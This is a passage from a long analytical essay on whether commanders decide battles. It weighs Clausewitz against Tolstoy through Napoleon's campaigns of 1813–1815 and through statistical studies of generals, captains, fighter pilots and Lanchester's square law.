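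Kutuzov did something similar at Moscow. By Tolstoy's figures he had little more than 50,000 men left against 100,000, and Tolstoy thinks this settled whether to fight before any council met. But Bennigsen, a senior general who wanted the chief command, argued for fighting in front of the city. He might well have lost the army if he had been in command.

Alexander's part in the later campaign is harder to judge. The Kirk Center's review says he planned his counter-offensive before Borodino, using other Russian forces to press on Napoleon's flanks and rear. Phull had proposed a similar move for July, which Clausewitz thought would have been the wildest folly. By autumn the French had over five hundred miles of road behind them, and the idea made sense. In November about 100,000 Russians gathered behind Napoleon near the river Berezina, against some 80,000 French and allied troops on the same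 flanks. They still failed to trap him, which Clausewitz takes as proof of how hard it is to cut off an army.

Alexander's refusal to make peace was the decision that mattered most. He had made peace in 1807 after Friedland, so his character alone cannot explain why he refused in 1812. Perhaps he had no choice. Officers had murdered his father in 1801, and many nobles would have considered peace with Napoleon in Moscow a betrayal. That would support Tolstoy's claim that the higher men stand, the less free they are. But some people at court wanted peace, reportedly including the tsar's brother Constantine, and Alexander could have listened to them. If he was free to do so, the outcome of the war depended on the resolution, in Clausewitz's sense, of one man who had never commanded an army in the field.

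## The campaigns of 1813, 1814 and 1815

In September 1812, while he was still in Moscow, Napoleon began replacing the army he was losing by ordering the conscription of 140,000 men in France and 30,000 in Italy. Many of the recruits got their basic training on the march to the front. In May 1813 he beat the Russians and Prussians with this new army at Lützen and again at Bautzen. The conscripts had little experience to give them confidence and little time to become well organised, so these victories seem to favour genius over the other explanations. But Leggiere (2003) points out in *From Berlin to Leipzig* that the French outnumbered their enemies that spring. Neither victory ended the war, and in June the two sides agreed to an armistice.

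### The Trachenberg plan

During the armistice, on 12 July, the Allies adopted a plan for each of their armies to avoid battle with Napoleon himself for the time being, threaten his communications and attack his marshals. According to *Trachenberg Plan, 12 July 1813*, the aim was to wear the French down and deny Napoleon a decisive victory.

Austria joined the war in August, which gave the Allies three armies in a wide arc around the French in Saxony. The Austrian Prince Schwarzenberg, the supreme commander, led the largest, the Army of Bohemia, with about 220,000 men. Blücher had about 100,000 in Silesia. Bernadotte, the French marshal who had failed to help Davout in 1806, was now crown prince of Sweden and covered Berlin with about 120,000. If Napoleon marched against one army, it would retreat while the other two moved against his flanks and the roads behind him.

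Leggiere counts 530,500 Allied troops in the field against about 422,000 for Napoleon. The Allies had a quarter more men but still preferred not to meet him in battle. Prince Andrei attributes belief in genius to flattery, but that cannot explain this caution, since nobody at Trachenberg was trying to please Napoleon. The Allies also had reason to judge him accurately, because every retreat gave up ground they would have to win back. They may have overrated him because of what he had done years before, but their opinion is still better evidence of his ability than any courtier's.

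### The marshals without Napoleon

When the armistice ended in mid-August, Napoleon marched east to destroy Blücher, who retreated as the plan required. Meanwhile Marshal Oudinot advanced on Berlin with 67,000 men. His columns took three roads through country so difficult that they could not support one another, and on 23 August the Prussians beat one of them at Grossbeeren, twelve miles from the city. Oudinot lost only about 3,000 men, but was so disheartened that he withdrew the whole army to the fortress of Wittenberg.

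By then Napoleon had learned that Schwarzenberg was advancing on Dresden, the main French base. He hurried back and left Marshal Macdonald to push Blücher over the river Bober and then stand on the defensive. Macdonald kept attacking instead. On 26 August, while his men were struggling across the rain-swollen river Katzbach, he unexpectedly met Blücher's army. He lost 15,000 men, and his army fell apart. That day and the next, Napoleon beat Schwarzenberg at Dresden, in the kind of battle the Allies had agreed to avoid.

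Two more French defeats followed. General Vandamme, pursuing Schwarzenberg's beaten army, was fighting its rearguard near Kulm when a Prussian corps ran into him from behind. He lost about 15,000 men, and the Allies captured him. Marshal Ney took over Oudinot's army and lost a third of it at Dennewitz.

| Battle (1813) | French commander | French army | Allied army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
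| Grossbeeren, 23 August | Oudinot | 67,000 | 120,000 | Allies won. French lost 3,000, Prussians 1,000 |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald | up to 130,000 | about 100,000 | Allies won. French lost 15,000 |
| Dresden, 26–27 August | Napoleon | 120,000 | 220,000 | French won. Allies lost over 30,000 |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | under 65,000 | 45,000 | Allies won. French lost 21,500, Prussians 9,700 |
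| Leipzig, October | Napoleon | 195,000 | 365,000 | Allies won. French lost 73,000, Allies 54,000 |

The strengths for Dresden are Clausewitz's, and the rest of the table is based on Leggiere's figures. Most of the strengths are for whole armies, though often only part of an army fought, so the comparisons are approximate. Macdonald and Ney probably lost to armies smaller than their own, while Napoleon beat one nearly twice the size of his.

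This is close to a natural experiment, in which events change one factor and leave the rest much the same. Napoleon was sometimes present and sometimes absent during the same war and season, but a good deal else varied too.

Napoleon kept his Imperial Guard with him, while five of the nine infantry divisions in the army he sent to Berlin were Saxon, Bavarian, Italian or Württemberg troops, some of whom had little reason to risk their lives for France. The ground and weather also differed, and a flooded river divided Macdonald's army. The marshals mostly faced Blücher and the Prussian general Bülow, who liked to attack, while Napoleon at Dresden faced the more hesitant Schwarzenberg.

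The Allies also chose when to fight partly according to who commanded the French, so a comparison of Napoleon's results with his marshals' is biased. They could wait to attack a marshal until conditions suited them, which makes the marshals look worse than they were. But when Blücher retreated from Napoleon in August 1813, there was no battle, so a count of victories leaves out some of the difference Napoleon made. These two biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

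The comparison also depends on the quality of the marshals. Leggiere thinks that Ney, Oudinot and Macdonald were at best fit to command a corps. Davout, perhaps the ablest of Napoleon's subordinates, spent the campaign at Hamburg. If Davout had led the army against Berlin and lost, the case for Napoleon's own ability would be much stronger, and if he had won, it would be weaker. The autumn of 1813 instead compares a very good general with several who were not up to the job. This still counts against Tolstoy, since the difference between a competent commander and an incompetent one is also a commander effect, but it does not show that Napoleon had the rare gift that Clausewitz describes.

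### Napoleon's share in his marshals' defeats

Napoleon had planned the operations that ended in these defeats and picked the men who led them, although he was not there himself. Leggiere blames the defeats largely on what he calls Napoleon's "master plan", an advance through Berlin to relieve the French garrisons farther east, which Napoleon hoped would drive the Russians and Prussians apart. The plan divided the French army between two objectives when it had barely enough men for one. Prussia had fought on after Napoleon took Berlin in 1806, so there was little reason to think losing the city would make it give up this time. Leggiere thinks Napoleon might have crushed the main Allied army at Dresden with a few more corps there. He admits that critics have the benefit of hindsight, and one of Napoleon's generals, Pelet, was still defending the plan years later. But Leggiere's main objection,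 that the plan departed from Napoleon's usual practice of going for the enemy's main army, doesn't depend on hindsight.

Napoleon also misjudged his enemies. He believed in mid-August that Blücher had at most 50,000 men, about half the true number, and he despised the Prussian militia. Before Dennewitz he promised to join Ney with reinforcements, but he had to go to Macdonald's rescue instead, and word of the change never reached Ney. Ney therefore marched east expecting to meet Napoleon and found two Prussian corps. This is a strong example for Tolstoy's case, because Ney's orders were out of date by the time he carried them out.

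The day before Grossbeeren, Napoleon complained in a letter that his generals had no confidence in themselves, and that wherever he was not present in person "the enemy's forces appear considerable to them". The remark was conceited but may well have been true. Leggiere thinks Napoleon was partly to blame, because he never saw the need for a proper general staff and often gave his marshals unclear instructions. An army that relies on one man's judgment is in trouble once it has to fight in three places. In 1805 and 1806 the corps system had made up for this reliance on Napoleon, since marshals like Davout could act on a general intention. The system worked much less well for separate armies several days' march apart.

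### What a reputation can do

Napoleon's reputation affected the 1813 campaign independently of his actions in it. Blücher retreated in August because Napoleon was coming, before Napoleon had outmanoeuvred him. A general who had lost all his skill would have had the same effect until his enemies noticed. The definition of the commander effect fits this case poorly because it assumes that the enemy's behaviour stays the same, and the allies behaved differently depending on who commanded the French.

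Neither Clausewitz nor Tolstoy makes much of the effect Napoleon's reputation had on his enemies. Clausewitz mentions the terror of Napoleon's sword in passing, but his chapter on genius is about what a commander perceives and wills, not what his enemies believe about him. Tolstoy thinks belief in genius is an illusion, but he does not consider that the illusion would have real consequences if the commanders at three allied headquarters shared it.

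Napoleon's fearsome reputation did not always help him. At Austerlitz he got the battle he wanted by pretending to be weak. By 1813 his enemies expected him to win, so they refused him battle, where he was strongest, and his skill was mostly wasted on marches back and forth between the Elbe and the Bober. Between the end of the armistice and mid-September, the French lost 150,000 men, and another 50,000 were sick.

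### Leipzig

In early October Napoleon gathered 140,000 men and tried once more to catch Blücher, who escaped with Bernadotte across the river Saale. Napoleon then decided to let the Allies come to him at Leipzig, even though he knew they would soon surround him. The Allies no longer had any reason to avoid him, since all three of their armies could now fight together.

At its height the battle of Leipzig involved 195,000 French and 365,000 Allied soldiers by Leggiere's figures, which are higher than Clausewitz's for both sides. Napoleon lost the battle and, with it, Germany. The Allies had outnumbered him by about five to four in August and now outnumbered him by nearly two to one. Some of the change came from his decision to leave troops elsewhere, including Davout's corps, and much of it came from hunger and his marshals' defeats. Battles fought in his absence therefore largely decided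 the outcome at Leipzig, where his enemies had the kind of superiority that Clausewitz thought would normally beat even a great general.

### Six days in February

The Allies invaded France that winter, with Blücher and Schwarzenberg advancing separately. Between 10 and 14 February 1814, in the Six Days' Campaign, Napoleon attacked Blücher's scattered army with about 30,000 men and beat one part of it after another, including at Champaubert, Montmirail and Étoges. He then turned on Schwarzenberg and beat parts of his army at Mormant and Montereau. Many people consider these among his finest victories. By the end of March the Allies were in Paris, and in April Napoleon abdicated.

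Clausewitz disagreed with the usual explanation of his time, that Napoleon had done everything a general could do and the odds were too great. In his chapter on criticism he says that everyone admired the way Napoleon struck first one enemy and then the other, but no one had asked what would have happened if he had kept striking Blücher and chased him to the Rhine. Clausewitz was convinced that this would have changed the whole campaign, and that the Allies would have retreated over the Rhine instead of marching on Paris.

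Clausewitz gives four reasons why Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher instead of turning on Schwarzenberg. First, changing direction wastes time, and an enemy who has just suffered heavy losses is the easiest to beat again. Second, Blücher had the smaller army but was the more important opponent, because he was enterprising and the others followed his lead. Third, he had lost so heavily, and had so few reserves behind him, that he would almost certainly have retreated to the Rhine. Fourth, Schwarzenberg's staff were, in Clausewitz's view, weak and irresolute. They knew exactly what had happened to their own army at Mormant and Montereau, but news of Blücher's disasters would have reached them from far away as an "avalanche of rumour" and frightened them more than their own defeats.

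That last argument is about belief, and it shows how seriously Clausewitz could take reputation and rumour when analysing a particular campaign. It is also the weak point of his proposal. A march to the Rhine would have left Paris exposed, and Clausewitz replies that Schwarzenberg would never have thought of going there. At the end of March, however, Napoleon did move east towards Vitry to threaten the Allies' rear, and they marched on Paris. Clausewitz answers that by then Napoleon had lost at Laon and Arcis, and that Blücher, with 100,000 men, was again in touch with Schwarzenberg. This is reasonable, but his alternative still depends on a guess that Schwarzenberg would not have dared to do the same earlier.

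Clausewitz also wrote two studies of the 1814 campaign in the early 1820s, which Moran finds somewhat unreal. In one, Clausewitz claims that diplomacy hardly affected the fighting, although politics forced Napoleon to keep his army between the Allies and Paris, since losing the city meant losing the war. He does not fully acknowledge the balance of forces until near the end, when Napoleon could collect perhaps 70,000 men to defend the capital against more than twice as many. Even if the proposed pursuit had driven Blücher back across the Rhine, the Allies would still have had most of Europe's soldiers, and they had shown the previous autumn that they could lose a large battle and keep going. A better decision in February might have prolonged the war by months, but it seems unlikely to have won it.

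### The gamble of 1815

Napoleon came back from exile in March 1815 and drove out the restored French king almost without a fight. The Allies declared war on him at once. In June he marched into Belgium against the two armies within reach, Wellington's and Blücher's. He beat Blücher at Ligny on 16 June, and two days later he attacked Wellington at Waterloo. The armies were roughly equal until Blücher's Prussians, whom Napoleon had thought beaten, arrived on his right.

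Clausewitz served in the 1815 campaign as a corps chief of staff and wrote his history of it between 1827 and 1830. Moran observes that he leaves himself out completely and gives Ligny nearly as much attention as Waterloo. He was interested in the commanders' reasoning. His main source was Napoleon's memoirs, which he used partly because they were unreliable, since he thought that whatever Napoleon most wanted to hide was probably important.

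According to Moran, Clausewitz's analysis starts from the political aims. Napoleon's aims towards the Allies were limited, because he only wanted them to let him keep the French throne. His means were limited too, since he had a few weeks to prepare and more than half a million men were converging on him. He could not hope to destroy that many soldiers, so he needed a victory impressive enough to persuade the Allies that removing him was not worth the losses. Wellington and Blücher would have been happy to see him hanged, and had so many men behind them that they did not need to weigh their losses closely. Napoleon therefore had to take enormous risks even though his aim was modest.

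Looking back, it is hard to see how Napoleon could have survived. Moran calls his defeat "severely over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Even if he had won at Waterloo, the Austrians and Russians would still have been coming. But people at the time could not know how it would end. They remembered that he had lost an entire army in Russia and was winning battles again within six months. Judged by what people knew then, as Clausewitz's critical method requires, Napoleon's attack was not absurd.

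It is less clear whether Clausewitz thought Napoleon could have succeeded. The best outcome he identifies is that Napoleon might have destroyed Blücher's army by pursuing it ruthlessly after Ligny, whatever Wellington did. This repeats his advice for 1814. He also says that Napoleon was balancing several other crowns besides that of France "on the tip of his sword", but he doesn't explain why defeating the Prussians would have halted the Austrians and Russians. Austria might have halted because it feared Russia, Napoleon had married its emperor's daughter, and its chancellor, Metternich, had tried to negotiate with him until almost the end in 1814. Moran notes that Clausewitz had asked of Prussia in 1806 how a victorious army would replace its losses before the next battle, but did not ask the same of Napoleon in 1815.

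In his history, Clausewitz criticised Wellington for spreading his troops out to cover every road on which the French might come. Wellington read part of it in translation and wrote a reply in 1842. *Introduction* (Bassford, 2010), an essay in a modern edition of both texts, explains that Clausewitz thought Wellington could have kept his troops together anywhere he liked and been sure that Napoleon would come to him, because Napoleon always went for the enemy's army rather than for places, and in 1815 his political position left him no other choice. In Bassford's view, Wellington misread this as recommending a great battle as a matter of principle. Wellington answered that the Allies had no need of one, because their numbers would crush Napoleon more surely and with fewer losses if they waited, while a defeat might have endangered the whole alliance. This is much the same reasoning as that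 behind the Trachenberg plan.

If Clausewitz is right, Prince Andrei is wrong to claim that nobody can foresee an enemy's intentions, since those of Napoleon, the supposed genius, were easy to foresee. Nobody can say how much a commander mattered without speculating about what might have happened. Wellington called it "useless to speculate" about movements that nobody had made, but his own argument for waiting is a claim about a campaign that never took place.

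### The last attack

By the evening of 18 June the Prussians had made Napoleon's position hopeless. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why We’d Be Better Off if Napoleon Never Lost at Waterloo*, he sent in eight battalions of the Imperial Guard sometime after seven in a desperate attempt to break Wellington's line. The attack failed, and by about eight he knew he had lost.

Clausewitz argues that a general should decide when to give up a battle mainly by comparing how many fresh troops each side has left. Modern battles, he says, wear armies down slowly, and battalions that have already fought are like burnt-out cinders. A general with fewer fresh troops than his enemy has as good as lost. If his line of retreat is also in danger, he should leave while he still has enough men to cover an orderly withdrawal. Courage and reason conflict at this point, and persevering beyond it is "desperate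 folly". His example is Waterloo, where Napoleon "spent his last farthing" on a battle that could no longer be saved and left the field a beggar.

Clausewitz is harsher still in his history of the campaign. He says that a great man would not have acted like this, and that Napoleon acted in "vulgar exasperation", like someone who has broken an instrument and angrily smashes the pieces on the ground. Moran therefore concludes that in Clausewitz's account Napoleon's character failed him in 1815, not his genius. This wording is slightly awkward in the terms of *On War*, which treats strength of character as part of military genius. Moran means that, in Clausewitz's view, Napoleon still saw what was happening but could not bring himself to act on it.

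Clausewitz had defended the march on Moscow on the grounds that the greatest daring is sometimes the greatest wisdom, so his criticism of Napoleon at Waterloo was not an objection to boldness itself. Moran presents the two cases as differing in what Napoleon could have known. The burning of Moscow had no precedent, but at Waterloo the Prussians were already on the field and Napoleon had understood what that meant. Clausewitz's rule about reserves also helps to distinguish character from obstinacy, because a general can count his remaining fresh troops without knowing how the day will end.

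A serious objection to Clausewitz's condemnation of the last attack comes from his own analysis of the politics. If only a great victory could save Napoleon's throne, an orderly retreat would have gained him a few weeks at most. Clausewitz also admits that battles that seem lost occasionally turn round, and a man who is ruined unless he wins that evening has reason to try even a very poor chance. So the last attack may have been quite rational for Napoleon, and Clausewitz's criticism is that he treated the army as his own stake. Moran says explicitly that Napoleon's duty was to France and to the soldiers, who would still have to live, or die, with the result after he had lost his crown. On this reading the verdict is partly moral, although it also follows from Clausewitz's view that war is an instrument of policy, so a battle that can no longer serve the state should not be continued.

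Napoleon held back the Guard at Borodino but used it at Waterloo, when there was almost nothing left to gain. Tolstoy would have welcomed the comparison with Kutuzov, who gave up Moscow to save his army.

### Winning battles and losing wars

Between 1813 and 1815 Napoleon won at Lützen, Bautzen, Dresden and Ligny, and won several battles in one week of February 1814, but he lost all three campaigns. His earlier victories had ended wars because the beaten side made peace. From 1813 the beaten side retreated, brought up more men and fought again. British subsidies helped make this possible, as did the new Prussian militia, which added about 120,000 men during the armistice of 1813 and doubled the size of Prussia's army. Winning battles now brought Napoleon much less political gain, whether or not his skill had declined.

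The most important decision of these years may have been one Napoleon made away from the battlefield, when he refused to make any major concession to Austria during the armistice. Austria had offered to mediate and asked him to give up the Duchy of Warsaw for partition, let Prussia expand in Poland, return the Adriatic coast to Austria and free Hamburg and Lübeck. Accepting these terms would only have opened serious talks, so it might not have brought peace. After he refused, Austria put about 127,000 men into the Army of Bohemia alone. Without them the Allies would have had roughly 403,000 men in August 1813, slightly fewer than Napoleon had.

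Clausewitz's theory can account for Napoleon's failure between 1813 and 1815, because he expected a supreme commander to be a statesman too. He denied Charles XII the title of genius by that standard. The same standard ought to have ruled out Napoleon, or at least put his title in doubt, yet Clausewitz went on naming him beside Frederick. He seems to have used the word "genius" both for brilliance in the field and for the rarer ability to get something lasting out of it.

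The main story of *War and Peace* ends with the French leaving Russia, so any account of how Tolstoy would have interpreted these campaigns in detail is partly guesswork. He could fairly claim that Napoleon, the most gifted commander of the age, did not control the outcome of his wars or, on several days in 1813, his own army. He could also point to the spirit of the Prussians. At Hagelberg, on 27 August 1813, a brigade of mostly militia routed a French division in five hours, largely with the butts of their muskets. Seven years earlier, Prussian regulars had been surrendering fortresses to a few hundred cavalry. Better organisation explains part of that change, but probably not all of it.

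Tolstoy could not fairly claim that it made no difference who was in command. The Trachenberg plan is awkward for his view because it rested on the assumption that Napoleon was more dangerous than his marshals, and because it worked as a plan. Three armies from several countries followed it well enough, for about two months, to produce the intended result. It was much looser than the dispositions Tolstoy ridicules, setting out what the generals should aim at and whom they should avoid, but not where they should march each morning. The Allies beat Napoleon without a genius in command, and carrying out the plan did not require one.

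## Statistical estimates of how much commanders matter

Tolstoy wanted historians to put battles, campaigns and whole wars into equations and look for laws in the results. Several researchers have since tried something similar, though often to measure the skill of generals, which Tolstoy had ruled out as a cause.

### Arsht's ranking of generals

Arsht (2017), in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, borrowed his method from baseball, where analysts estimate how many more games a team wins with a certain player than with an ordinary replacement. His data, taken from Wikipedia, cover 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals. His model uses the numbers of troops engaged to estimate an average general's chance of winning each battle, and compares this with the result. If that chance was 30 per cent, a general who wins is credited with 0.7 of a win, and one who loses has 0.3 deducted.

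Arsht's model ranks Napoleon first, with 16.7 wins above average, and Julius Caesar second, with 7.4. Arsht counts 38 victories for Napoleon in 43 battles, so by his figures an average general with the same number of troops would have won about 21 of them. Part of Napoleon's lead comes from the length of his career, because the model adds up a general's scores from each battle instead of averaging them. A general who fought ten battles could not have matched his total even by winning all ten.

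Wikipedia is a doubtful source for estimating how much commanders matter because famous battles are the most likely to have articles. Hickman's *Butcher's Bills* (2023) describes an earlier study that used Wikipedia's accounts of major battles and found 102 French victories and 41 defeats. Hickman used a printed chronicle of the wars of 1792 to 1815 that includes raids, sieges and skirmishes, and found 442 French victories and 470 defeats. The number of Napoleon's own battles is also uncertain. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Grand Army and Its Victories, 1800–1807* puts it at about sixty.

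A more serious weakness is that Arsht's model omits troop quality. A general's score therefore rises if he leads trained veterans against recruits and falls if his men are badly supplied. Robert E. Lee, the Confederate commander in the American Civil War, has a negative score.

Arsht also credits each side's result to one named commander. Kutuzov could therefore take the blame for the defeat at Austerlitz, a battle he had advised the tsar not to fight, and a source that treated Jena and Auerstedt as one battle would credit Napoleon with Davout's victory. The model counts only battles, so losing an army on the retreat from Moscow does not lower Napoleon's score.

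Clausewitz could point to Arsht's ranking, in which armies under Napoleon did far better than their numbers explain. But Tolstoy could call the unexplained part x, the spirit of the French soldiers, and this would be consistent with the model.

### Napoleon and other French commanders

Hickman's peer-reviewed study uses a better test, comparing French armies with and without Napoleon. From the 945 engagements with usable figures, he estimated how the chance of a French victory changed with the ratio of troop numbers, the period, the number of national armies involved, whether the fighting was in Spain, Portugal or Russia, and whether Napoleon was in command. Napoleon's presence multiplied the odds of a better result by about five, with a wide margin of error of roughly 2.7 to 9.4. If another French general had an even chance, Napoleon would have about five chances in six.

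The estimate is large, but the model as a whole explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in results. That low figure is only weak evidence against Napoleon's importance, because he commanded in only a small share of the engagements and could not have affected the rest directly.

The model's handling of troop numbers is more doubtful. Taken literally, it implies that Napoleon's presence was worth as much as going from equal numbers to more than seven to one, which is hard to believe. The list includes many small, lopsided engagements, which probably make numbers look less important than they were in large battles. Some of the effect attributed to Napoleon may therefore be due to the size of his armies.

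*The Emperor on the Battlefield* (Lotzin, 2013) tested whether Napoleon's superiority over his rivals could be measured. According to Hickman, Lotzin analysed 158 major battles from the same chronicle and found that Napoleon's presence doubled the French odds for every 17,000 French soldiers on the field. That would multiply the odds by four for an army of 34,000, and by about twenty for the 73,000 at Austerlitz. This fits Clausewitz's belief that genius matters more at higher levels of command. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that Napoleon's largest armies contained his best troops.

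Lotzin begins with the Duke of Wellington's remark that Napoleon's presence on the field "made the difference of forty thousand men". Wellington explained the remark in an 1836 memorandum, which Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reads as a comment on Napoleon's power rather than his tactical skill, though people usually quote the remark as a tribute to genius. Napoleon was the sovereign of France as well as the chief of its army, so he could give himself the best regiments and promote whom he liked, and he had no government at home to fear.

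Hickman's estimate combines all this with Napoleon's judgment in the field. It also has the same bias as the comparison of 1813, when the allies tried to fight the marshals and avoid the emperor. So the figure of five measures everything that changed when Napoleon was present, which is more than the commander effect.

Two of Hickman's other results fit Tolstoy's view. Napoleon's presence made no detectable difference to the French share of the losses, though this estimate is imprecise. The French were also more likely to win an engagement in Spain or Portugal than elsewhere, although the war there drained France and ended in defeat.

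### Generals in other wars

Very little peer-reviewed work separates a general's effect from his army's. Most studies correlate traits of generals and armies with victory instead of following a general from one army to another.

In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes two statistical studies of how much commanders matter. The first, "Was Napoleon a military genius? Score: Carlyle 1, Tolstoy 1" (1979), found that both the individual and the circumstances accounted for a significant part of military success in Napoleon's time. The title refers to Thomas Carlyle, the Scottish writer who argued that great men make history.

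The second study, from 1980, covers 326 land battles. Simonton could identify the winner 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, from four facts: the generals' years of experience, their winning streaks, their willingness to attack, and whether an army had a divided command. The first three describe the general but do not isolate his skill, because a winning streak may be due to a good army, and a general may attack because he knows his army is stronger.

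In a smaller set of 205 battles, Simonton found that circumstances mattered more than the general in explaining which side inflicted heavier losses than it suffered. Hickman's results for Napoleon are similar, as Napoleon affected who won but had no detectable effect on relative losses. Tolstoy judged battles by losses when he worked out his ratio of spirit, so he would have found less evidence of the general's influence than someone who counted victories.

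In *On the Production of Victory* (2002), Rotte and Schmidt studied battles from 1600 to 1973, treating success as the output of several inputs, as economists do with factory production. They found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout, and that leadership, morale and surprise continued to matter as weapons improved. Leadership is the hardest of these to measure, because someone has to judge it after the battle, knowing the result.

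### Captains

*Frontline Leadership*, a working paper by Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), best separates a leader's effect from his unit's, though at a much lower rank, that of captain. It uses records of 2.2 million Union soldiers in the American Civil War. About one in ten deserted, and the army rarely punished them, so a captain had to hold his company of about a hundred men together mainly by influence.

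Ferrara and colleagues scored each captain by how few of his men deserted in weeks without fighting, allowing for the size and type of the company, where its men came from, the week of the war and the colonel above him. In 19 major battles, desertions on the day of battle and the two days after rose by 2.5 per cent under the better half of the captains and 4.3 per cent under the worse half.

A captain's score had no connection with his predecessor's score or with the company's earlier desertion rate, which suggests that the good captains did not simply have good companies. Ferrara and colleagues also looked at companies whose captain had died in the previous battle, because such a death changes the leader for reasons that have little to do with his men. When leadership improved as a result, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7 per cent. This is close to the test needed for Tolstoy's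 equation, because much the same soldiers served under a different captain.

The better captains were also more likely to be killed, and so were their men, which suggests that these captains led from the front. *Leaders* (Costa 2014), a peer-reviewed study of the same war, likewise found that leading by example from the front reduced desertion.

Captains explained more of the variation in desertion than colonels or generals did. In *Frontline leaders are disappearing. The Civil War shows why that’s a problem*, a newspaper column about the study, Van Dam (2026) puts a captain's influence at more than three times that of any general. He concludes that an army with excellent captains and mediocre generals would be several times more effective than one with a brilliant general and poor captains. The study does not support this, because it measures whether men stayed, and a company that stays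 can still be sent to the wrong place. In *What makes Effective Leaders?*, an earlier version of the research, Dippel and Ferrara (2023) say that their measure leaves out strategic and military thinking.

Clausewitz believed that a leader's will can keep tired and frightened men going, and the evidence on the captains confirms this. But he thought the commander-in-chief's will mattered most, and Tolstoy could fairly say that the men who shared the Union army's danger kept it together.

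### Thirty-eight wins in forty-three battles

According to a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi once asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in a hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that luck alone would produce about as many. Hunter, in *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, traces the story to the historian John Keegan.

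Luck of this kind cannot explain Napoleon's record. But the answer changes enormously if his army gave him better than even odds.

| Chance of winning each battle | Chance of at least 38 wins in 43 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 8 million |
| 2 in 3 | 0.1 per cent |
| 3 in 4 | 2.6 per cent |
| 5 in 6 | 26 per cent |

If the French army was so good that any competent general would have won three battles in four with it, a general chosen at random would have had only a 2.6 per cent chance of a record like Napoleon's. But people single out Napoleon because his record was so good, and the best record in any group usually owes something to luck. Few generals fought 43 battles, though, so there were not many others who could have had such a record by chance.

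The last row of the table is Napoleon's chance of winning a battle under Hickman's estimate if other French generals won half of theirs. That chance easily explains his record, but it is not independent confirmation, because Hickman and Arsht must have used many of the same battles. The record of 38 wins could come from an excellent army with some luck or from an excellent general with an ordinary army, and the record alone is not enough to tell which. The results of other French generals make it unlikely that the army alone gave him a three-in-four chance of winning, at least over the whole period.

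The calculation also assumes that battles are independent and that the chance of winning is the same in each. But a victory frightens the next opponent and encourages the winner's men, and a general has some choice about when to fight, so his chance of winning depends partly on him.

Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Theory of aces*, applied similar reasoning to the German fighter pilots of the First World War. The most successful, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80 victories. The 2,894 pilots were credited with 6,759 victories in total, and 810 of them died or were captured. If every pilot had faced the same risk of defeat in every fight, about 11 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would win 80 times would still have been 29 per cent. Simkin and Roychowdhury then estimated how much the pilots differed in skill, and concluded that Richthofen was most likely only in the top 27 per cent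 for skill.

Among the pilots Simkin and Roychowdhury studied, the risk of defeat fell from about 25 per cent in the first fight to around 3 per cent after ten or so. Veterans therefore differed greatly from beginners, whether by talent or by experience, though Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that all of the difference was talent. Their work shows that among good pilots the highest score is weak evidence of who was best. The same probably applies to generals. Napoleon may well have been much better than most commanders without being as far ahead of Caesar as Arsht's figures suggest.

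### Lanchester's square law

The engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that, when soldiers can all shoot at one another, an army's strength depends on the square of its numbers. Suppose one army has A men, each shooting with effectiveness a, and the other has B men, each shooting with effectiveness b. The first army loses men at the rate bB, and the second at the rate aA. The quantities aA² and bB² therefore always shrink by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant, and the army with the larger figure wins.

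Under Lanchester's square law, 40,000 men will wipe out 20,000 equally good ones and have about 34,600 left. For an army to beat twice its own numbers, each of its men has to be more than four times as effective. At the odds Clausewitz gives for Leuthen, 80,000 against 30,000, each Prussian would have had to be worth about seven Austrians. Almost nobody would believe that, and Clausewitz did not need to, because the law assumes that both armies fight all at once, which a general can prevent. If 30,000 men fight 40,000 equally good ones in two separate halves, they beat the first half and have about 22,400 left, then beat the second and finish with 10,000. This is roughly what Napoleon did to Blücher's scattered army in February 1814.

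The square law makes a strong case for generalship, but it fits real battles poorly. Hickman summarises several tests. Willard examined 1,088 battles between 1618 and 1905 and found that the ratio of forces did not explain who won. Another researcher found the ratio a poor predictor in 60 engagements of the Second World War in Italy. A study of 618 major battles from all of recorded history found that the twentieth century was the only period in which the larger army usually won.

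A review on the Dupuy Institute's website reports that an early study of the 1945 battle of Iwo Jima found a reasonable fit between Lanchester's equations and American casualties, but that later studies were less supportive. It adds that theorists have done far more work on the equations than on testing them. *Lanchester combat models*, an introduction to the mathematics, also finds that the equations do not fit past battles closely, and recommends the law mainly as a way to make students of tactics think.

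One reason for the poor fit is that armies seldom fight until one side has no men left. At Auerstedt the Prussians gave up with most of their men unhurt. Another is that a general with fewer men usually avoids battle unless he has some other advantage. In the battles that took place, the smaller army therefore had a better chance than its numbers suggest, so a list of those battles will understate how much numbers matter. Tolstoy can point out that the law ignores the fact that men stop fighting when they lose heart, but the law also ignores the general's decision to accept or refuse battle.

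Lanchester's square law also casts doubt on Tolstoy's equation. In Tolstoy's example, ten battalions destroy fifteen and lose four. The square law makes the winners about 3.5 times as effective as the losers, close to Tolstoy's 3.75. But Vitányi, in *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"*, supposes that a million men beat ten and lose one. Tolstoy's method then makes the million ten times as spirited as the ten, while the square law makes each of the million about 20,000 times less effective. So x, Tolstoy's measure of an army's spirit, depends on the formula as well as on the soldiers.

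### Twenty gambles

We can infer little about who wins wars from Arsht's or Hickman's figures. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), Cathal Nolan, a historian who wrote a book on how wars have been won and lost, was surprised to conclude that generals matter far less than people usually believe.

Suppose a commander has a 95 per cent chance of winning each decisive gamble, and a single loss ruins him. After ten gambles he has about a 60 per cent chance of being unbeaten, and if he is, people will probably call him infallible. By the fourteenth he is more likely than not to have failed, and his chance of surviving twenty is about 36 per cent (0.95^20). If twenty equally good commanders each took twenty such gambles, about seven would remain unbeaten and thirteen would be ruined.

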